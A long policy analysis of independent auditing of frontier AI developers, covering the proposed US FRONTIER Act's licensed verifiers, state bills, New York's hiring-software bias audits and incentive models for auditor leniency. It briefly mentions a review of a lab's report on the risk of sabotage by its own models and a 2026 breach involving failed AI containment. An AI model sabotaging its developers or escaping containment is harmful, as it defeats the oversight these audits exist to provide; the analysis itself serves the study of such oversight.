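A very large developer would also have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its precautions are good enough, including those for models it uses only internally. Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

This test leaves much to judgement. Suppose two IVOs agree that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and that the worst plausible disaster would cost $1 trillion, but one puts the chance of that disaster at 1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. The model passes under the first estimate, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, and fails under the second, which makes it $100 billion. Both IVOs could be sincere, and the developer could hire the one that would pass its model, as an issuer of complex bonds might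 choose the rating agency with the more favourable view.

IVOs would also partly set their own standards. Each licence applicant must submit a plan describing the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would keep them up to date and which subcontractors it would employ. The Under Secretary must find every element of the plan adequate and set minimum requirements for all assessments. Two approved IVOs could still use different methods, and the bill lets the developer choose which IVO to use.

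The IVO would report at least every six months. The bill sets out what happens each time:

1. The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
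4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Because the government receives the report at the same time as the developer, the developer cannot read an unfavourable report and then withhold it. But the bill does not forbid an IVO from discussing a draft with the developer first, so developers could still get private previews like those that rating agencies gave banks.

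An IVO must disclose some findings before its next report. If it learns that its earlier approval no longer holds, perhaps because a model has developed new abilities, it must tell both the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, at first for up to 45 days and then through renewable orders of up to 90 days. Violating such an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

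The bill also has something close to a back-check, because the Under Secretary may at any time require an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. But the Under Secretary does not have to do so, and the bill does not require a fixed share of assessments to be repeated, as was required in Gujarat. It is also unclear who would choose the second assessor. The Under Secretary can require the developer "to obtain" an assessment, which suggests that the developer would choose, or can require "a licensed IVO" to prepare a report, which might allow the Under Secretary to choose.

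### What the federal bill leaves to regulators

The ban on contingent fees applies to the yearly audit, but the section on IVOs contains no such ban. It leaves conflicts of interest to regulations, which the Under Secretary would have to write within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Those regulations would have to make IVOs disclose where their money comes from and ensure "adequate independence from the artificial intelligence industry". An IVO would have to show this independence to get a licence, even though its clients would be among the largest companies in that industry.

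The bill does not provide for IVOs to be randomly assigned or rotated. Developers would not have to explain why they had replaced an IVO, and nobody would have to ask the departing IVO for its account. The Under Secretary would still learn of the change, because each of the developer's responses has to name its IVO. The Under Secretary might be able to add rules on rotation and dismissal under the general power to regulate IVOs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence.

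The start date for these assessments is also uncertain. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June and the first yearly audits by January 2028. But the duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to do the work. The bill sets no deadline for that licence, so if no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin.

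### Losing the licence, but not the lawsuit

An IVO has more to lose from a wrong approval than most of the certifiers in earlier sections. The Under Secretary must revoke its licence if models it verified turn out to have lacked adequate precautions, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer's failure to act was to blame.

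The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if the IVO's plan was materially misleading, if the IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, if it loses its independence, or if technology makes its methods obsolete. Subcontractors would have to meet the same rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, and the IVO would remain responsible for their work.

The U.S. House of Representatives text would make lawsuits much less of a threat to a licensed IVO by giving it immunity from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the injured person must prove by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. An IVO that followed the bill's requirements and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of wilful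 misconduct as a matter of law. Claimants could not demand its internal e-mails until the court had ruled on any motion to dismiss the case.

Because the exception covers only death and injury, an IVO that deliberately approved a dangerous model would be immune if the model caused $2 billion of property damage without hurting anyone. The immunity might not apply to a $20 million loss, since the bill's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion. An IVO that later lost its licence would keep the immunity, which depends only on whether it had a licence when it made the assessment.

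The bill also bars IVOs from knowingly making false statements in their reports. It sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that break the rules on assessment, but none for IVOs. Apart from a court order to comply, the main sanction for a dishonest IVO would therefore be losing its licence. The immunity does not cover the auditors who do the yearly compliance check.

### The four arrangements compared

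The Illinois column describes the text of 19 May 2026:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes, from 2028 | No | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for very large developers |
| Who selects the auditor? | Developer | Developer or another client | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
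| Who pays? | Developer | Developer may pay, at market rates | Developer | Not stated, but presumably the developer |
| Contingent fees | Banned | Banned for IVOs | Banned | Left to regulations |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | IVO must manage conflicts and stay free of client's control | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Mostly left to regulations |
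| Licensing | None | Optional designation, which the state can withdraw | None | Required, with mandatory revocation on listed grounds |
| Who receives the report? | Developer, then officials and the public in redacted form | Not stated | Developer, then the public in redacted form and the Under Secretary in full | Under Secretary and developer at once, then the public in redacted form |
| Rotation of auditors | None | None | None | None |
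| Disclosure of dismissed auditors | None | None | None | None, though each response names the current IVO |
| Auditor's liability | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule | Immune, except for wilful misconduct causing death or serious injury |

The most common safeguard is a ban on contingent fees, but auditors can still hope to be rehired. An AI developer could replace a strict auditor under any of these laws and bills without having to announce the change, as a listed US company would.

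### Where the federal bill stands

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. It grew out of a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September.

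One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill that month. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also hoped to add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

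OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill on 15 September, when its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the proposal for independent audits at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. The company had supported state AI laws before, but this was the first time it had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI would almost certainly count as a very large developer, so the requirement would apply to it.

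Other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme, and Virginia a study due in November 2026. In New York, legislators have introduced bills.

The federal bill could override some of these state measures. It would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party auditing. Illinois's yearly audit requirement looks like such an obligation, unless courts decide that "new" excludes laws that states have already passed. California's SB 813 would be more likely to survive, because it does not require developers to do anything.

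The Illinois General Assembly text lets the state accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own if those rules require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. A developer could then use one audit for both governments, and Illinois could withdraw its acceptance if the federal rules became weaker. If the FRONTIER Act overrode the Illinois audit requirement, the state would lose that option.

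## What AI audits have shown so far

New York City was the first place to require outside bias audits of commercial AI systems. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023 and covers software that scores or sorts people applying for jobs or promotions. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for racial and gender bias, and publish the results. Employers choose and pay the auditor, as AI developers could under the laws and bills of 2026.

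### How the New York audits work

The auditor calculates how often the software selects people from each group, then divides that rate by the rate for the most-selected group to get an impact ratio. If the software advances 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, though other discrimination laws still apply.

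The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the software, but does not need a licence. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also let the auditor decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### How many employers published an audit

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. Wright and colleagues report in *Null Compliance* (2024) that 18 of the employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the software.

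Employers that published no audit were not necessarily breaking the law. The law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, and employers decide for themselves whether it does. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave the software's score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up e-mail, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such software, considers its software exempt or is ignoring the law.

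### Audits that employers paid for and did not publish

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors said in interviews that many, perhaps most, of the hiring tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues found one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the software in New York.

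Employers had a financial reason to hide a bad result. The maximum fine for a continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost much more. An employer can hide a bad audit without shopping for a second auditor or finding one willing to give it the result it wants. Even an honest auditor's findings can stay hidden, because the auditor does not have to send its report to the city, which keeps no central register of audits.

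Some employers do publish unfavourable results. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53 per cent of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding of nine low ratios in 386, because one report can contain dozens of ratios.

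### How the auditors worked

*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts. One auditor said the guidance barely covered sampling, so anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick data that made a client look good. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women. Some employers had their own staff do the audit, arguing that another department counted as independent.

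Many of the auditors interviewed worked for companies they already knew, and some earned more from advising clients on AI than from auditing them. Auditors in this position could cater to their clients, but the interviews cannot show how often that happened. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports did not take part.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits that could not have revealed bias, no matter who paid for them. When an employer has too little real data, an auditor may use artificial test data. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

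Missing data was a more common problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor left out applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Suppose the software selects 50 per cent of men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women whom the software rejected, it selected 45 of 150 women and the ratio is 0.6. Among audits that disclosed how many applicants were left out, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 under such extreme assumptions. The figure falls to 28 per cent if the applicants left out had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

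One auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even when it lacked data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published report in which this auditor had failed a tool. Clients whose tools failed could have kept their reports private, so outsiders don't know the auditor's true pass rate.

The published reports also contain little evidence about shopping for auditors. Three of the 11 auditors produced over half of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and almost all of these employers and vendors had kept the same auditor. Those that switched in search of a better result may be among the many that published nothing the second year. A back-check on a full set of data would show whether an auditor had been lenient, but none of these studies includes one.

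### How the city enforced the law

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints from the public, but applicants often did not know that software had screened them. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). State auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). In a summary reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller said the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

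The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting Group, one of the three busiest auditors under the law, and DCI would gain business from stricter enforcement. In November 2026, WilmerHale told companies in *Don’t Try This in New York City* to expect the department to be more aggressive in general, with more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine.

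New York's experience is therefore stronger evidence about weak enforcement than about who pays the auditor. Changing who pays would not have helped with employers that declared themselves exempt or hid their audits.

### Who pays for tests of frontier models

Outside testing of the most capable AI models has been mostly voluntary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice up to January 2026. Several of its authors work for organisations that test AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work first-hand but also stand to gain if more developers want audits.

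Evaluators are generally funded by a mix of charitable donations and payments from developers. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has £66 million in annual funding, do not need developers' fees. But even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access to its next model, and so has a reason to avoid offending it. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure as a risk but document no case of an evaluator giving in to it.

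### Who controls access and publication

Most evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. A few get early access, but rarely more than a few weeks before release. They seldom see the training data or the model's internal workings. Some developers also refuse to promise not to train on an evaluator's test questions, which could inflate later results.

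Developers and evaluators usually negotiate confidential contracts that set what the evaluator may test and publish. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing but does not name the testers, so outsiders cannot check whether the testers have a conflict of interest or whether the company has dropped a tester for being too critical.

METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models went further than most because METR saw internal evidence about the models. In a related analysis, METR read an unredacted safety document and could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. A similar check would be useful in Illinois, where the developer may redact the auditor's report.

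Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and consider this review one of the first audits to reach the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet technically feasible. At the lower levels, even a fully independent auditor must trust some of what the developer says.

### Rules for independent auditors

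Brundage and colleagues recommend rules for several kinds of conflict of interest. Most come from financial auditing, and some are hard to apply in an industry with few clients and few experts:

| Source of conflict | Recommended rule | Difficulty in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Must not depend on the result | The auditor may still hope for repeat work |
| Reliance on one client | No client provides a material share of income | There are few frontier developers |
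| Shares in the developer | Lead auditor owns none directly, and other team members disclose theirs | Many experts own shares, and shares in private companies can be hard to sell |
| Consulting | Strict separation from auditing | Auditors may need the extra income |
| Moving between developer and auditor | A waiting period | Long waits would exclude scarce experts |

In other fields, a client often counts as material once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's income. If an AI auditor worked only for seven frontier developers that paid equal fees, each would provide 14 per cent of the auditor's income, which is below the 15 per cent limit but above the 10 per cent one. If two auditors divided the seven developers between them, each client would provide 25 or 33 per cent. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could also work for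 smaller AI companies.

A higher limit would be easier to meet but would weaken the protection that the kosher agencies and UL got from having thousands of clients.

The rule on shares has a similar weakness. A specialist who owns shares in a developer may join the audit team after disclosing them, as long as someone else leads the audit. If nobody else on the team understands biological weapons, the lead auditor may be unable to challenge the specialist's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does the work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

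They do not think such rules are enough while developers choose and pay their auditors. They call for progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026, but recommend none in particular because there is little evidence about which would work.

### A disclosure standard written by evaluators

In December 2025, METR, RAND, Transluce and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets rules on independence and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer. The forum recommends AEF-1 as a baseline for contracts between evaluators and developers.

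A common standard could make it harder for a developer to reject one evaluator's terms and find a less demanding one. This would work only if most capable evaluators insisted on the standard, much as the main classification societies agreed on rules for ships that change certifier. The evaluators also wrote the standard for themselves and need developers' cooperation to do their work, so they have some reason not to demand too much.

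Disclosure helps only if readers can act on it. A government or an insurer could reject a report from an evaluator that got half its income from one developer, but a member of the public could do very little with that information.

### Paid certificates and shared blind spots

A company can also pay an outside certifier for a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so it does not establish that a particular model is safe. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers, including rules on impartiality.

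Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that auditors' professional codes wrongly treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. The paper grades an auditor's independence from its client from 0 to 3. A company that reviews itself gets 0, a separate team within the company gets 1, and an outside firm that the company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the client appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. On this scale, an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier paid by its client could not score above 2, however impartial its staff.

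They grade two other threats to an audit separately, and the lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. One threat is that the audited company could have altered the evidence, such as its own logs. The other is that auditors may use an AI system to do the checking, and it may miss the same faults as the system it examines.

If two systems each miss 20 per cent of faults, 4 per cent of faults will get past both when their errors are independent, but 12 per cent will when the correlation is 0.5. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Even an auditor chosen and paid by a government could make errors correlated with the developer's if it used the developer's own model to check the developer's work.

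### What voluntary tests leave open

No frontier developer has yet undergone a compulsory audit like those Illinois plans for 2028. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors, but Meta had not signed by January 2026.

Results from voluntary testing could overstate or understate how well future audits will work. Developers that invite outside evaluators may be more careful than those that don't, so a compulsory scheme would also have to deal with less cooperative developers. But today's evaluators have little power to demand documents, and a law could give them that power.

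The auditors may change too. Many of today's evaluators are non-profits with a strong interest in safety, like UL in its early years. Compulsory audits would create a larger market and probably attract firms that care more about keeping clients.

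## Would AI certifiers show the same weaknesses, and what are the alternatives

On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would each hire an external auditor by the end of the month. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. If the companies choose and pay these auditors themselves, some of the largest AI developers will have issuer-pays auditing a year before Illinois requires it.

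### The case for competing verifiers

Government agencies understand frontier AI less well than its developers do, and detailed rules soon go out of date. But if developers write the rules, nobody answerable to voters decides how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a way around both problems. Hadfield is a legal scholar and Clark a co-founder of Anthropic. Their scheme has four steps:

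1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators, and can switch to another.
4. The government checks the results and suspends or revokes the licences of regulators that fall short.

The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on strictness, because they must all achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. This principle dates from an earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can invent better tests, and hope that competition will draw investors and engineers into doing so. To check facial recognition for bias, for example, one regulator might inspect the training data, another might test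 the system's results, and a third might use jury-like panels. Regulators would also have a reason to expose rivals that cheat.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary version. Developers certified by a licensed private body would be protected from most lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If the body turned out to be negligent, the government could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose that protection. A careful developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a lenient body that also certifies reckless rivals.

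Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts that competition will produce a "race to the top" in testing, but acknowledges that the market has not yet developed at scale.

Weil expects the opposite, because a verifier that needs repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a developer that shops around will find the most lenient one. Weil doubts that licensing can solve this. To catch lenient verifiers, the government would need experts who could second-guess technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies. Weil argues that if the government had such experts, there would be much less reason to use private verifiers.

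### How far the comparison with rating agencies holds

Weil likens the verifiers to the credit rating agencies before 2008, but Hadfield and Clark blame the agencies' failure on a lack of government oversight and the agencies' protection from lawsuits. They argue that the remedy is to supervise private regulators properly. The FRONTIER Act would send verifiers' reports straight to a government official, which nobody did with credit ratings. But it would also protect verifiers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, much as the law once protected the agencies.

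Oversight works only if officials can recognise a bad verifier. New York licensed its emissions-testing garages and audited every one, yet garages with more rivals nearby still passed more cars. The government could compare the accident rates of self-driving car companies under different regulators, but AI catastrophes are too rare for such a comparison. Suppose that each of five developers has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year under strict verifiers and a 2 per cent chance under lenient ones. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 61 per cent with strict verifiers and 36 per cent with lenient ones, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence that the verifiers were strict.

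In Hadfield and Clark's example, a panel of experts would license companies to test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. The panel would judge whether each company's methods justified "high confidence" that the models could not. This is a sensible way to begin, but the licence would depend on an opinion about methods instead of a measured outcome. The licensed companies could compete by being lenient wherever the panel failed to notice.

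Smaller incidents may provide earlier warnings. Weil argues that the breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in July 2026 revealed weakened safeguards and failed containment, which would also contribute to the worst scenarios. Verifiers could build a record on such incidents if developers report them.

Much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who never used the product. Developers still have some reason to want a credible verifier. Ball expects them to rely on their reputations to sell AI to large companies, especially in regulated industries. But a bank buying an AI system to process loans will mainly want to know whether it makes costly mistakes in that work. The bank has much less reason to pay for a careful check on whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon.

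AI tests leave room for honest disagreement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Participants in Fathom's workshop said that typical tests use a handful of prompts, but real failures can emerge after hundreds of exchanges. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for testing them. As with complex bonds, a developer gains more from shopping among verifiers when honest verifiers disagree more.

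A developer can also influence the result by choosing what to submit for testing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may correctly approve a company's best-known model while missing a riskier one that the company uses internally. Even when the model is the same, the version that customers use may have a new tool or a looser filter, so the test results may not apply to it.

A shortage of experts would make all this harder. NTIA, a US government agency, reported complaints in *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) that there were too few people to evaluate AI systems and that companies can capture the auditors they hire. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* warns that the supply of capable auditors is lagging and that audit quality could fall without clear rules. But scarcity could also protect verifiers, because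 a developer can't easily dismiss one if all the others are fully booked.

### Five developers and four verifiers

Suppose five developers each pay $20 million a year for verification, and four verifiers share the work. Three verifiers have one client each and the fourth has two. If a client leaves, a verifier with one client loses all its income and the verifier with two loses half.

Each contract earns the verifier a profit of $4 million a year, which is worth $40 million today if we discount future income at 10 per cent a year. Suppose that a developer is 50 per cent likely to leave after an unfavourable report. Being strict then costs the verifier $20 million on average. If it writes a lenient report instead, there is a 5 per cent chance that someone will expose it, and it would then lose its licence and all its clients:

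| Number of clients | Income lost if one leaves | Expected cost of being strict | Expected cost of being lenient | Chance of exposure needed to keep it strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $20 million | $2 million | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | $20 million | $4 million | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | $20 million | $10 million | 10% |
| 15 | 7% | $20 million | $30 million | 3.3% |

With equal clients, this is the reputation inequality in a simpler form. A verifier that cares only about profit stays strict if

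number of clients × chance of exposure ≥ chance of losing the client by being strict.

The size of the fee does not appear in this formula because a higher fee would raise the cost of losing a client and the cost of a scandal by the same proportion. Higher fees would still pay for better work. Leniency becomes more attractive when exposure is delayed. If exposure came ten years after the report, the expected cost to a verifier with one client would fall from $2 million to about $0.8 million.

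The result depends heavily on the assumed 50 per cent chance of losing the client. If developers want strict verifiers, as Ball hopes, the chance might be 5 per cent, and even a verifier with one client would have no financial reason to be lenient. Reynolds and Francis found that audit offices were stricter with their largest clients, so dependence on a client does not always lead to leniency. But those auditors feared lawsuits, and the FRONTIER Act would largely protect licensed verifiers from them.

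Other business would also help, if a scandal would put that business at risk. A verifier with one frontier client would need other business worth $360 million today, nine times the value of its frontier contract. A large accounting firm might have that much, but a small specialist in AI testing would not. Hadfield and Clark imagine private regulators that spread their income across many companies in many countries, but accept that a market with only two or three developers could hardly sustain competition among regulators.

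Having so few developers and verifiers also weakens Ball's safeguard against a race to the bottom. Three of the five developers have a verifier to themselves, so they could not lose their legal protection because of another client's disaster. The government might also hesitate to revoke one of only four licences when the remaining verifiers were already short of staff. Licensing would not save the government much work either. Hadfield and Clark suggest that it could oversee five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies, but here it would oversee four verifiers instead of five developers.

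### What a ban on contingent fees leaves untouched

In the example, the certifier receives $20 million whether or not its report is favourable, so a ban on contingent fees would change nothing. All the pressure comes from the certifier's hope of being hired again. A ban on owning shares removes a separate reason to be lenient, since an approval might raise the share price, but it doesn't affect that hope either.

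A single fixed term, with no dismissal or renewal, would go further. But the verifier would still need work afterwards, and only four other developers could offer it. Those developers would probably know how it had behaved, so it might be lenient with one client to impress the next, as in Frenkel's model, where certifiers have a private reputation among clients.

### Comparing the alternatives

Several remedies would reduce this pressure by changing who chooses the verifier, who pays or how often someone discovers a bad report:

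| Remedy | Does the developer still choose? | Who pays? | Would more bad reports come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a public body | No | Developers, through a fee | Not by itself |
| Pooled levy | Possibly | Developers together | Not by itself |
| Rotation | Yes, among the others | Developer | Perhaps, when a successor reviews old work |
| Disclosure of dismissals | Yes | Developer | Perhaps, if the dismissed verifier can speak |
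| Public re-testing | Yes | Developer, plus the government for re-tests | Yes |
| Government examiners | No | Taxpayers or a levy | Only if others check the examiners |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, it chooses the insurer | Developer, through premiums | Not directly, but insurers pay for some mistakes |

### Assignment and pooled funding

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. A developer could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The Gujarat experiment gives the idea some support, though it tested assignment together with back-checks and other changes.

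The main difficulty is the small number of auditors. If there are four, but one recently advised the developer and another has no expert on biological weapons, the clearinghouse has only two to choose from. The fees would also be optional, so a developer that disliked its auditors could threaten to stop paying. Congress could make the fees compulsory, but companies would resist that more than optional fees.

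Under a pooled levy, an auditor's income does not depend on any one developer. Anthropic has called for pooled funding and safeguards against auditor shopping, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that a separate organisation run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool money. Under that plan, assessors would have to show that they have experience testing AI systems and good internal security.

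Pooling the money achieves little if each developer still chooses which verifier receives it. In the example, all five developers could pay into a $100 million fund, but a verifier would still lose $20 million a year if its client switched to another verifier. A levy therefore has to come with a system that assigns verifiers to developers, or at least with a fund manager who chooses the verifiers.

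### Rotation and disclosure

Rotating verifiers limits how much each can earn from one developer. But with four verifiers and a change every three years, a developer would have used them all within 12 years. Each new verifier would need time to understand the developer's systems, and in Italy the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first years after a forced change of auditor. AI changes so quickly that a verifier might never fully catch up. Rotating only the individuals in charge would lose less knowledge, but their firm would still want to keep the client.

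A less demanding remedy is to disclose dismissals. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public tracker that names each developer's lead auditor and reports its recent conclusions. Because there are only five developers, journalists and officials would notice every change. A rule could also let a departing verifier explain to the government why it left. No current US law or bill on AI audits requires such an explanation. However, disclosure would not reveal cases where a verifier gives in to the threat of dismissal, because there would be no dismissal to report.

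### Public re-testing and government examiners

Re-testing changes the other side of the inequality by making exposure more likely. A verifier with one client stays strict only if a lenient report has at least a 50 per cent chance of being exposed. If a government team could recognise 80 per cent of the lenient reports it re-tested, it would have to re-test about 63 per cent of that verifier's assessments to reach that chance. This is far more than the 20 per cent of readings checked in Gujarat, but five developers with two reports each a year would produce only ten assessments annually, so the government could re-test most of them.

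The main objection is that test results are uncertain. If the government team finds a danger that the verifier missed, the verifier may have been lenient or unlucky, or the model may have changed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they see any results. A re-test could then at least show whether the auditor had followed its own plan.

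How the government pays private regulators also matters. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled AI companies that can see how thorough their private regulator is before deciding whether to take risks. Paying the regulator only for the unsafe behaviour it catches works badly in this case, because it discourages careful checking. Suppose that careful checking costs $1 million more per company and each catch earns $3 million. If the companies see that the regulator is careful, they behave safely, so it catches nothing and loses $1 million on each. It does better by giving up careful checks, and the companies then start taking risks.

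Bova and colleagues recommend paying the regulator unless the government finds that it missed something it should have caught. If the payment is again $3 million, a careful regulator earns $2 million after costs. A careless one, whose clients take risks, keeps the full $3 million unless the government notices. So careful work is more profitable only if the government discovers more than a third of the failures that careless regulators miss.

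In their model, such a market balances safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation does. The result supports Hadfield and Clark, but it depends on a vigilant government and assumes populations of 50 regulators and 50 AI companies.

The government could instead do all the testing itself. Its examiners would not need to win clients, and they could see every developer's systems and compare them. Ball objects that agencies adopt technology slowly and that Congress may not fund them properly. Ball cites the agency that enforces US export controls on AI chips, which has outdated computers and too little money even though the controls have support from both parties. But Ball concedes that the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States have hired able experts. Every remedy faces a shortage of experts, and splitting them among four competing verifiers might make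 the shortage worse.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil's alternative is to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer would assess the developer, or hire specialists to do it, and set a premium. If the insurer underestimated the risk, it would pay the resulting claims, and if it overestimated the risk, it would lose the client to a rival. The insurer could also require better security or monitoring as a condition of cover. Policies would last a year, and a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a new assessment.

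A developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that ignored a danger would risk its own money. The closest precedent is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund. Among other things, it rates cars on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians, because insurers pay for many of those injuries. It is a better parallel for AI than UL is today, since pedestrians, like most potential victims of an AI catastrophe, did not choose the product. However, car crashes happen every day, so insurers soon learn whether the ratings predict claims. An AI insurer might collect premiums for years before finding out that it had charged too little.

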